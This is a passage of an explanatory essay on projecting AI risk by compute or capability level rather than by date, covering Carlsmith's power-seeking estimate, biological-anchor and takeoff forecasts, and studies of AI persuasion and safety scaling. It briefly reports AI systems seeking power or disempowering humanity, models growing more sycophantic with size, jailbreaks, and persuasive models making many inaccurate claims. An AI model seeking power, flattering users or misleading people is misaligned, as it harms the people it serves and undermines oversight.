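# Projecting AI risk by compute or capability level instead of by calendar year

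## What does it mean to index a risk projection to compute or capability?

A projection of AI risk is an estimate of how much harm AI will do, or how likely it is to cause a particular harm. Most projections are tied to a date, such as the billions of dollars of damage expected by 2030 or the probability of catastrophe by 2070. An indexed projection uses a level of AI development instead of a date. The level may be an amount of computing power ("once someone trains a model with 10^27 operations") or a capability ("once a model can do X"), and the author estimates the harm expected at that level, whenever it is reached. Climate scientists already make projections this way, using degrees of warming instead of years. The practice is newer for AI, and the units are less settled.

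An invented claim about cybercrime, indexed to a date, might read: "By the end of 2030, criminals who use AI will be causing an extra $1 billion of damage a year." Indexed to a capability level, it becomes: "Once criminals have a model that scores above 80% on a certain test of hacking skill, they will cause an extra $1 billion of damage a year." *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for the second kind of claim, in which a score on a test justifies 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

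The dated forecast contains two claims, that criminals will have good enough models by 2030 and that damage on this scale will follow. If 2030 passes without that damage, readers cannot tell which claim was wrong. The indexed forecast contains only the claim about damage, and requires no view on whether a model will reach 80% next year, in 2040 or never. However, no event can refute the indexed forecast until a model reaches that score, and an official with a budget for 2029 cannot use it without a separate estimate of timing. The forecaster must also name the test and the score, and stand by the damage figure even if a model reaches that score next month, before defenders have prepared.

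### The harm curve and the progress curve

The progress curve, x(t), gives the level of AI, x, that will have been reached at calendar time t. The harm curve, r(x), gives the expected harm, or the probability of harm, at level x. A dated projection combines the two curves into r(x(t)), which gives the harm at the level reached at time t.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on the harm curve, with extra damage of $1 billion a year at level 1, where models are now, and $10 billion at level 2. Ana expects level 2 in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2036, so for 2030 Ana forecasts $10 billion and Ben $1 billion. Their forecasts differ tenfold because they disagree about how fast AI is improving, not about how dangerous it is at a given level. Matching forecasts can also hide a disagreement. Cem shares Ben's slow timetable but thinks level 1 is enough to cause $10 billion of damage, so his forecast for 2030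 is the same as Ana's. He would spend money on defences against models already on sale, while she would watch for the next ones.

A well-known dated estimate can be split into the chance that a capability arrives by a given year and the risk once it has arrived. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The 5% is the product of the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first, which Carlsmith gave 65%, is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand what holding power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The other five concern what happens after that. They include strong incentives to build such systems (80%), safe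 versions being much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones (40%), and some deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).

If the arrival premise is true, the estimate rises to about 8% (5% divided by 65%). The three harm premises just listed multiply to about 21%, which is Carlsmith's implied chance of trillion-dollar damage by this route once the systems are feasible. He invites readers with other views on timing to replace the 65% with their own number, or to choose another milestone of AI progress. A reader certain of arrival would therefore get 8% instead of 5% without changing any opinion about whether AI will be safe.

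The separation is not quite complete, though, because "by 2070" applies to all six premises. Systems that arrive in 2035 have thirty-five years to go wrong before the deadline, while systems that arrive in 2068 have only two. A true harm curve would need to measure time from arrival, for example as harm per year at level x or harm within ten years of reaching it. Carlsmith attached little weight to the date. He chose 2070 to remind readers that many of them would live to see the answer, and he held that his main arguments do not depend on the systems appearing in any particular period.

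The same split appears in a public dispute over how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and remakes the world within years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that the effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in 2025, both sides accept that "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it came into use within the decade. They disagree about when and how it will come. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario was published in April 2025. Every dated forecast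 built on those medians slipped by two to four years within months, but the claim about what strong AGI would do needed no revision.

They agree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, which developers could reach only through long feedback from the real world. On that view, a fast arrival differs from a slow one even if the resulting systems have the same abilities, and a slow arrival might be compatible with seeing AI as "normal technology". Harm would then depend on how quickly x had risen as well as on x itself, so r(x) would be missing a variable.

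Climate science offers the clearest precedent for separating the curves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes heatwaves, droughts and floods at "global warming levels" such as 1.5°C or 2°C above the 1850–1900 average. According to the IPCC's *Regional fact sheet*, these levels serve as a common scale that does not depend on when the warming occurs or which emissions scenario causes it. The IPCC determines timing separately, by finding the first twenty-year period in each simulation whose average temperature reaches the level and recording its central year. Simulations reach 2°C in different years, and some never do. The IPCC therefore separates the question of which emissions lead to a given temperature from the question of what the impacts are at that temperature. The method is harder to apply to AI, which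 has no unit as widely agreed on as the degree.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

One candidate for x is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is a total, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The totals are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and 10^27 FLOP is two OOMs, or a hundred times, higher.

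Raw compute is a flawed measure of progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute older methods would have needed to produce the same result. If a new training method does with 10^26 FLOP what used to take 10^27, a model trained with that 10^26 FLOP has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. This correction makes levels comparable across years, but it also makes them less certain, because a developer can count operations but has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved.

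The other candidate is capability, meaning what a model can do. Evaluators usually measure it with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which they can score any model. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Murray and colleagues use the term "key risk indicator" for a benchmark score, or another measurable quantity, that a risk analyst uses to estimate the inputs of a risk model.

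*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and predict, but it is the furthest removed from risk, which is what matters. Estimates of risk itself are still highly unreliable. Capability falls between the two, both in how easily it can be measured and predicted and in how closely it tracks risk.

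Each link of the chain can have a threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model gets extra scrutiny. A capability threshold is a stated ability at which people judge the risk to change, or at which a duty begins. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Compute and capability thresholds are points on the horizontal axis, a risk threshold is a point on the vertical axis, and the harm curve converts between them. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, using the curve to work out the ability at which a model would exceed it, and then watching for that ability. They recommend the curve as an aid to judgement, not a formula.

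Since no model has yet reached most of the levels of interest, analysts mostly build harm curves from conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds, without estimating how likely the condition is. Researchers ask biosecurity experts for forecasts of this kind, and Murray and colleagues do the same for cybercrime. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at a given step of an attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve more than nine times out of ten. Each answer gives a point with a range around it, and interpolating between the points produces a curve.

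An expert's estimate depends heavily on what else they imagine along with the condition. A model that can solve the hardest task will also be able to do many other things, and Murray and colleagues tell their experts to take those into account. Experts must also imagine the world around the model, including its defences, laws and other models, so two experts who imagine different worlds are answering different questions.

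### Arrival, harm and rule

People describe three different activities in terms of capability levels and often confuse them: forecasting when a capability will arrive, forecasting the harm given that it has arrived, and making a rule that takes effect when it arrives. A formula that Murray and colleagues quote from earlier work by Wisakanto and others separates the two forecasts. The probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm results if someone does. The first factor is a forecast of arrival, and the other two belong to the harm curve.

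A rule is a decision, so it cannot be true or false and does not belong in the formula. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, has a "High" threshold for "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It also sets in advance which test results would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. When a company announces that a model is "High", it is reporting that a rule now applies, not an estimate of how much harm the model will do. The same review scored the framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability.

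Rules that look alike can also depend on different measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

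An indexed projection can go wrong without anyone noticing when rules change the harm expected at a given level. If a company must lock a model down once it reaches level x, the harm at level x will be lower than without the rule. Anterola and colleagues account for this by estimating the extra harm from a model that anyone can use through a public interface, then multiplying it by a factor s for the actual conditions of release. The factor is 1 for public access and less than 1 for access limited to trusted users. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since users can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Their values for s are illustrative guesses, but the structure matters more. Each way of releasing a model has its own harm curve, so a projection must give the release conditions as well as the capability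 level to identify which curve it uses.

### Two conditions for a useful index

An index is worth using only if people can measure it before the harm occurs and the harm depends on it more closely than on the date.

The count of successful AI-assisted attacks would fully satisfy the condition about dependence but fail the one about measurement, because it rises only as the damage is done. Training compute does very well on measurement, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A benchmark score can't be measured until there is a model to test, but it can still be measured before release. The calendar year is also an index, and no index is easier to measure in advance, so the case for replacing it rests entirely on dependence.

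Writing risk as r(x), a function of the level of AI alone, assumes that the expected harm from a model of a given level would hardly change over ten years. If it would change a great deal, risk also depends on the date and should be written r(x, t). There are good reasons to expect some change. Koessler and colleagues list factors besides capability that drive risk, including the number of malicious actors, their resources and willingness to use a model, and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes the link between capabilities and societal risk as highly dependent on context. Carlsmith observes that a system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its own time, and those improve with the years as well as with AI. Risk can also increase over time, because a model that ten well-guarded companies hold today may be free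 to download in three years, with the same abilities and many more users.

Carlsmith also argues that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them, which would make the same level of compute or capability more dangerous when the world reaches it quickly. These complications do not rule out an index, which requires only that harm follow the level more closely than the date. How closely harm follows the level is an empirical question, and Murray and colleagues warn that risk models are still hard to check because data on harm directly traceable to AI are scarce.

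## How do forecasts measured in training compute work?

The most detailed forecasts with training compute on the horizontal axis estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when anyone could afford it. They don't forecast the harm such an AI might do. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Matthew Barnett made the best-known ones between 2020 and 2023. Several of their dates now look wrong, but forecasters still use much of the reasoning, part of which doesn't depend on dates.

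### Biological anchors

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated its arrival in three steps while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She put a probability distribution over the FLOP that someone would need to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She then lowered the requirement year by year to allow for better algorithms. Finally, she estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year, given falling chip prices and growing budgets. In symbols, the probability of transformative AI by year t is

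P(t) = Pr[R × a(t) ≤ C(t)]

where R is the uncertain requirement with 2020 algorithms, a(t) is the fraction of it that developers still need in year t, and C(t) is the compute they can afford.

The distribution over R is the most subjective part. Since nobody had trained a transformative model, Cotra looked to biology for quantities of computation that might be comparable, and called them anchors. Three of her six anchors start from the human brain. She assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training requirement is then a product:

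training FLOP = (FLOP per second of thought) × (seconds of thought per training example) × (number of examples)

The number of examples rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model must run before it gets useful feedback. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to master a new profession might need months of experience for a single example. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her three neural-network anchors differ only in horizon length, but their medians range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

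The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 operations per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised that about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than children do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, had trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading. The evolution anchor is her estimate of the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at a time, which gives 10^41 FLOP over the history of animals with neurons. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA.

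| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human's learning, with a large penalty | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
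| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra also gave no probability to transformative AI requiring less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and she lowered the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run of 2019, which produced the StarCraft II-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it.

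The table's probabilities, added up from the anchor that requires the least compute, reach 35% at the genome anchor and 65% at the medium horizon. The overall median is therefore around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, eleven or twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reported the resulting probabilities of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability for this century could not have exceeded 90%, because Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI before 2100 if even evolution's compute was too little.

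The only date in the table is the reference year for algorithms, which works like the base year in a price index. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP means little unless the forecaster says which year's algorithms would use it.

### The gap between partial and full automation

Cotra modelled a single threshold, with chips and algorithms improving steadily until someone crosses it. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what happens before that point, when AI can do some but not all of the work of AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) therefore marks two points on the compute axis. At the lower one, AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. At the higher one, it could perform all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and take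 less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

Davidson measures the distance between the two points in effective compute. His best guess was that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much as training the less capable one, or 4 orders of magnitude, with a range of about 1 to 9.

Davidson gives evidence for both a small and a large gap between the training compute needed to automate a fifth of the economy and the compute needed to automate all of it. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as those of chimpanzees, who could not do a fifth of our jobs. By the scaling rules for language models, a model three times larger needs about ten times the training compute, so the gap could be as small as one order of magnitude (OOM). But AI has strengths that humans lack, such as tireless attention and a huge memory, and may use them to automate a fifth of the economy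 long before it can do the rest. Davidson also noted that language models were on course to solve some benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less training compute than others, and he expected tasks across the whole economy to vary more than that.

Forecasters can convert a gap in compute into a length of time by estimating how fast compute will grow. Davidson expected effective compute in training runs to grow by more than 5 times a year during the transition, and possibly by 100 times, as investment rose rapidly and AI systems took over parts of the research. Growth of 5 times a year would close a 4-OOM gap in a little under six years, and growth of 100 times a year would close it in two. Allowing for uncertainty in both the size of the gap and the growth rate, he gave even odds that the transition would take less than three years, about 25% that it would take less than one, and about 80% that it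 would take less than ten. All these figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

Forecasters can estimate the speed of the transition without estimating its date, but the two are related. Davidson's median requirement for full automation was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered it to 10^31, the probability of a transition in under a year rose from 25% to about 40%, because a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. This matters for harm curves because, if full automation requires little compute, the world will probably also have less time to adapt between the first serious harms and the much larger ones.

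Davidson distinguished what AI can do from what people use it for. He thought that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, while the use of controllable AI could take about ten years to spread as widely. Harm from ordinary commercial use would follow the slower schedule.

### A ceiling from scaling laws

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, at the research institute Epoch AI, avoided biology altogether. Their "direct approach" starts from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data:

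L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the error a perfect predictor would still make, because text is never fully predictable. The excess error, L minus E, measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing. The smaller it is, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart.

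Barnett and Besiroglu then asked how much text a model should have to write to fool an expert. If scientists could read thousands of tokens without telling the model's research from a colleague's, the model could presumably do scientific research, which they expected to transform the economy. Epoch AI's online forecast, built on this idea, sets the required length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens by default, with a middle value of about 21,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. Human judges also need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge, according to an internal poll at Epoch, so at the middle values the model would need to fool the ideal judge for only about 400 tokens. That length and the scaling law determine how much excess error the model can have, and therefore how much training compute it needs.

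The result is a soft upper bound. Training a model to imitate human scientists until nobody can tell the difference should be enough to automate their work, but developers may find a method that needs less compute. Epoch therefore shifted the distribution down by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10^25 FLOP by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. With that correction and trends in spending, chips and algorithms, the default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Epoch warned readers not to take these numbers as its researchers' considered view.

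Barnett himself centred his distribution near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Its standard deviation was about 3 orders of magnitude, so he gave roughly two-thirds probability to requirements between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP. A critic who read the peak of the published bound off its graph as about 10^35 FLOP accused him of treating an upper bound as a best guess. Barnett replied that he had already lowered his estimate by a few orders of magnitude for that reason. His median date was 20 to 30 years after 2023, much later than the calculator's, because he added time for regulation and other delays and for the chance that the whole model was wrong.

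His 10^32 is 4 orders of magnitude lower than Davidson's 10^36, partly because the two estimates use different base years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the three-year gap accounts for about 1.4 orders of magnitude, which leaves a real disagreement of 2 to 3.

### Twelve extra orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent months changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet to find out why he expected transformative AI so much sooner than she did. He explained in a comment on Davidson's post that the main reason was the distribution over training requirements. He wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs* to get people arguing about that distribution. It describes five things developers could build if they suddenly had a trillion times more compute but no new ideas. One is OmegaStar, a vastly enlarged AlphaStar. Kokotajlo thought that something on the list would very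 probably work. He argued that anyone who agrees should put about 80% of their probability on requirements within 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute, where Cotra had put about 50%.

He didn't expect anyone to get 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute soon. He wanted people to take the next 6 more seriously. His critics objected that showing a project would succeed with a trillion dollars is little evidence that it would succeed with a million.

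Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that 6 or fewer extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute are needed, a 30% chance that 7 to 12 are, and a 50% chance that more than 12 are. Kokotajlo's examples persuade her to cut the 50% to 20%, which frees 30 percentage points. If she spreads them in proportion to her earlier probabilities for the other two ranges, the chance that 6 OOMs are enough rises from 20% to 32%. But if the examples convinced her only that brute force works on an enormous scale, all 30 points could go to the range from 7 to 12, and the chance that 6 OOMs are enough would stay at 20%.

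One critic used an example with two coins to show that this reasoning is sound. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3, but the chance of a 1 is still 50%.

Kokotajlo conceded that readers are not completely ignorant of how the evidence bears on each possibility. He argued instead that someone who puts 60% between 7 and 12 OOMs, and very little just beyond, claims to know the requirement more precisely than anyone does. He suggested that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough should give at least 50% to 9 and 25% to 6. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it works by restricting the shape of the distribution. The thought experiment itself still provides almost no evidence about whether 6 OOMs would be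 enough.

The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of distribution. With its standard settings, Davidson's model put AGI around 2043. Kokotajlo entered his own median requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, along with a smaller gap and faster returns to software research, and got runaway progress in mid-2028.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the record since

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw no reason to expect engineers to need the same amount of computation as brains or evolution used. He also expected new ways of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent them. He thought Cotra's dates were too late because, if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones.

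Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on a plausible date, as he argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. His defense works only if the limits hold, and the upper one is doubtful. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects to using the anchor as an upper limit because of this omission.

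Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices quite well. But she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the component she said she had studied least. She had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of about 10.7. If these rates stayed constant, growth of 12 orders of magnitude would take nearly 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch's measurements, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

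Alexander judged that Yudkowsky had so far been wrong that a new paradigm would overturn the calculation, but right that the dates were too late. He thought another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, was partly right that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a single trend. Nostalgebraist had mainly meant the falling price of computing, but the decisive trend turned out to be improvement in algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that Cotra entered key rates as fixed numbers. This made her forecast look more certain than it was and left less than a 10% chance for dates as early as those forecasters now favour.

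Events have tested how fast compute and algorithms improve, but not how much compute transformative AI needs, because by Alexander's account nobody had built AGI when he wrote. Crox's date of 2030 therefore combines a measured rate of improvement with a guess about the compute required. Alexander found that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date as all the anchors together. That makes the forecast less sensitive to how the anchors are weighted, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is correct. Growth of 10.7 times a year from 2020 to 2026 comes to about 6 orders of magnitude, so developers are only now reaching the levels over which Kokotajlo and his critics disagreed.

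In 2025 and 2026 forecasters still used effective compute as a common scale, extrapolated it from measured trends, and reran Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research. They relied much less on the biological anchors, but they kept a changed version of Cotra's idea of a horizon. She meant how long a model waits for feedback during training, while "time horizon" now usually means the length of task a finished model can complete. Kokotajlo's AI Futures team has guessed that AI will need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it seriously speeds up its own development.

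### From arrival to harm

None of these models contains a harm curve. "Transformative" describes the size of a change, whether good or bad. Davidson came closest to linking a harm to a capability level when he wrote that AI would probably need to perform more than 85% of cognitive tasks before it could disempower humanity, but that estimate doesn't give the probability of disempowerment.

The distribution over requirements can still be part of a harm curve, because it gives a probability for each level of compute. On Barnett's distribution, a training run of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms has about a 50% chance of being enough for transformative AI, and a run of 10^29 has about 16%. Someone who thought transformative AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe could multiply these probabilities by 10% and get a risk of 5% at 10^32 and 1.6% at 10^29, without choosing a year. The 10% would have to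 be estimated separately, and the calculation would miss all harm from less capable models. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen, or a criminal break into a bank, might need far less compute than one that can do everyone's job.

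## How well does training compute predict harm?

Cotra, Davidson and Barnett estimated how much compute a powerful AI would need, but not how much harm it would do. Testing whether harm rises with compute requires measuring a potentially harmful ability in models of many sizes. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models persuaded 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

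### Persuasion across four orders of magnitude

Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of 10 points means that people rated the position 10 points higher, on average, than they would have without the conversation.

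The comparison by compute included seventeen of the models. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Hackenburg and colleagues call this measure "effective compute", but they don't adjust it for better algorithms, so it is plain training compute. For open models, they calculate it as six operations per parameter per token of training data.

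Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). These models had very different post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so the researchers also gave a set of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25), which is the cleanest evidence that scale itself makes a model more persuasive.

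Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the slope for the open models, so compute may still have mattered, but it was no longer a good predictor of which model would persuade best. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, with perhaps five or six times the compute, moved them by 10.5, and Grok-3, with about twelve times, by 9.1.

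An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 8.6 points, though it was probably the same size as the newer one. In a direct comparison the two versions differed by 3.5 points, while the fitted line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundred times more compute. OpenAI's changes to post-training therefore had a larger effect than that much extra compute would, and an index based on compute would have put both versions at the same level.

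The researchers also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. It wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of mind, picked the best one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which took about fifty times more compute to train. The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's ability, because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o. Even so, nobody could have predicted the result from Llama's training compute alone.

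### What the 2026 experiments add

The same group later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Newer models beat championship debaters by 6.0 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The researchers didn't plot these results against compute, but one condition is directly relevant to whether compute predicts harm. They slowed the AI to a human debater's pace by cutting its messages from 294 words to 55 and making it wait about a minute and a half before each one. This made it 4.2 points less persuasive, and it did no better than coached debaters.

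Slowing a model down reduced its persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in compute would add on the 2025 line, even though its training was unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. It still suggests that a harm curve for persuasion has to specify both how people will use the model and how much compute went into it.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better than training compute did. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones about 12. Across thirteen conditions, some human and some AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In the 2025 study, it explained an estimated 75% of the variation among companies' own models, for which compute had explained little. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people.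 In one of the 2025 experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

A forecaster would therefore predict a model's persuasiveness better from the number of claims it makes than from the FLOP used to train it. But nobody can count a model's claims, or measure its benchmark score, until the model exists.

Shifts on an opinion scale are also only an indirect measure of harm. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The damage that persuasive AI does to an election, for example, would depend on how many voters chose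 to have long political conversations with it and how often, which can't be inferred from the rate at which persuasion increases with compute.

### Other safety measures

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with compute. A better score on such a benchmark may mean only that the model is more capable.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates planning skill from "safety intention", the tendency to avoid danger, in 18 open models of different sizes that planned a robot's actions. Larger models produced more safe plans, but the rate of safe plans rose only 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable ones (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). Safety intention stayed between 38% and 57% whatever the model's size, and most of the improvement in safety came from better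 planning. Plans that work but are dangerous therefore also become more common as models grow.

Other risks do not all change in the same direction with scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results for each type of risk and finds some that worsen with scale, some that improve and some that do neither. Results for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, fall into all three groups. Larger models give in sooner when an attacker fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Models trained with human feedback became harder for testers to break as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and another study found no relation to size between 7 billion and 70 billion. Within one family of image-handling models, a measure of sycophancy rose from 72% to 95% with size, while a measure of careless guessing from a question's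 wording fell from 28% to 5%.

Canale also measured how much work it takes to keep a risk below a fixed level as models grow. He writes this as

B = a × N^α

where B is the work, N is the size of the model or some other proxy for its capability, and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the work grows more slowly than the model. Canale found an exponent of 0.60 for making one family of text classifiers resist attack, which means that a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training. For correcting false answers in Qwen2.5 models the exponent was about zero (−0.05), and for correcting risky stated attitudes it was 0.48. He could not settle whether sycophancy falls below 1.

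These are first measurements by a single author, on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems. He also proves that extrapolating from small models can underestimate the exponent for larger ones. Suppose the total work is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5. At N = 1, the first term is a hundred times larger than the second, and the measured exponent is about 0.5. At N = 100, the terms are equal and the exponent is 1. At N = 10,000, the second term is a hundred times larger than the first, and the exponent is almost 1.5. A risk that is too small to notice in today's models can therefore determine the slope in later ones. In Canale's data, the local slopes for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1 among the larger models.

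### Why a fixed number of FLOP buys more each year

Even a curve that perfectly predicted harm from raw training FLOP would soon go out of date, because efficiency improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute. These improvements come from better model designs, training methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most of the gain to data, though its author isn't sure the numbers add up. Developers used to train on web text with little selection. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

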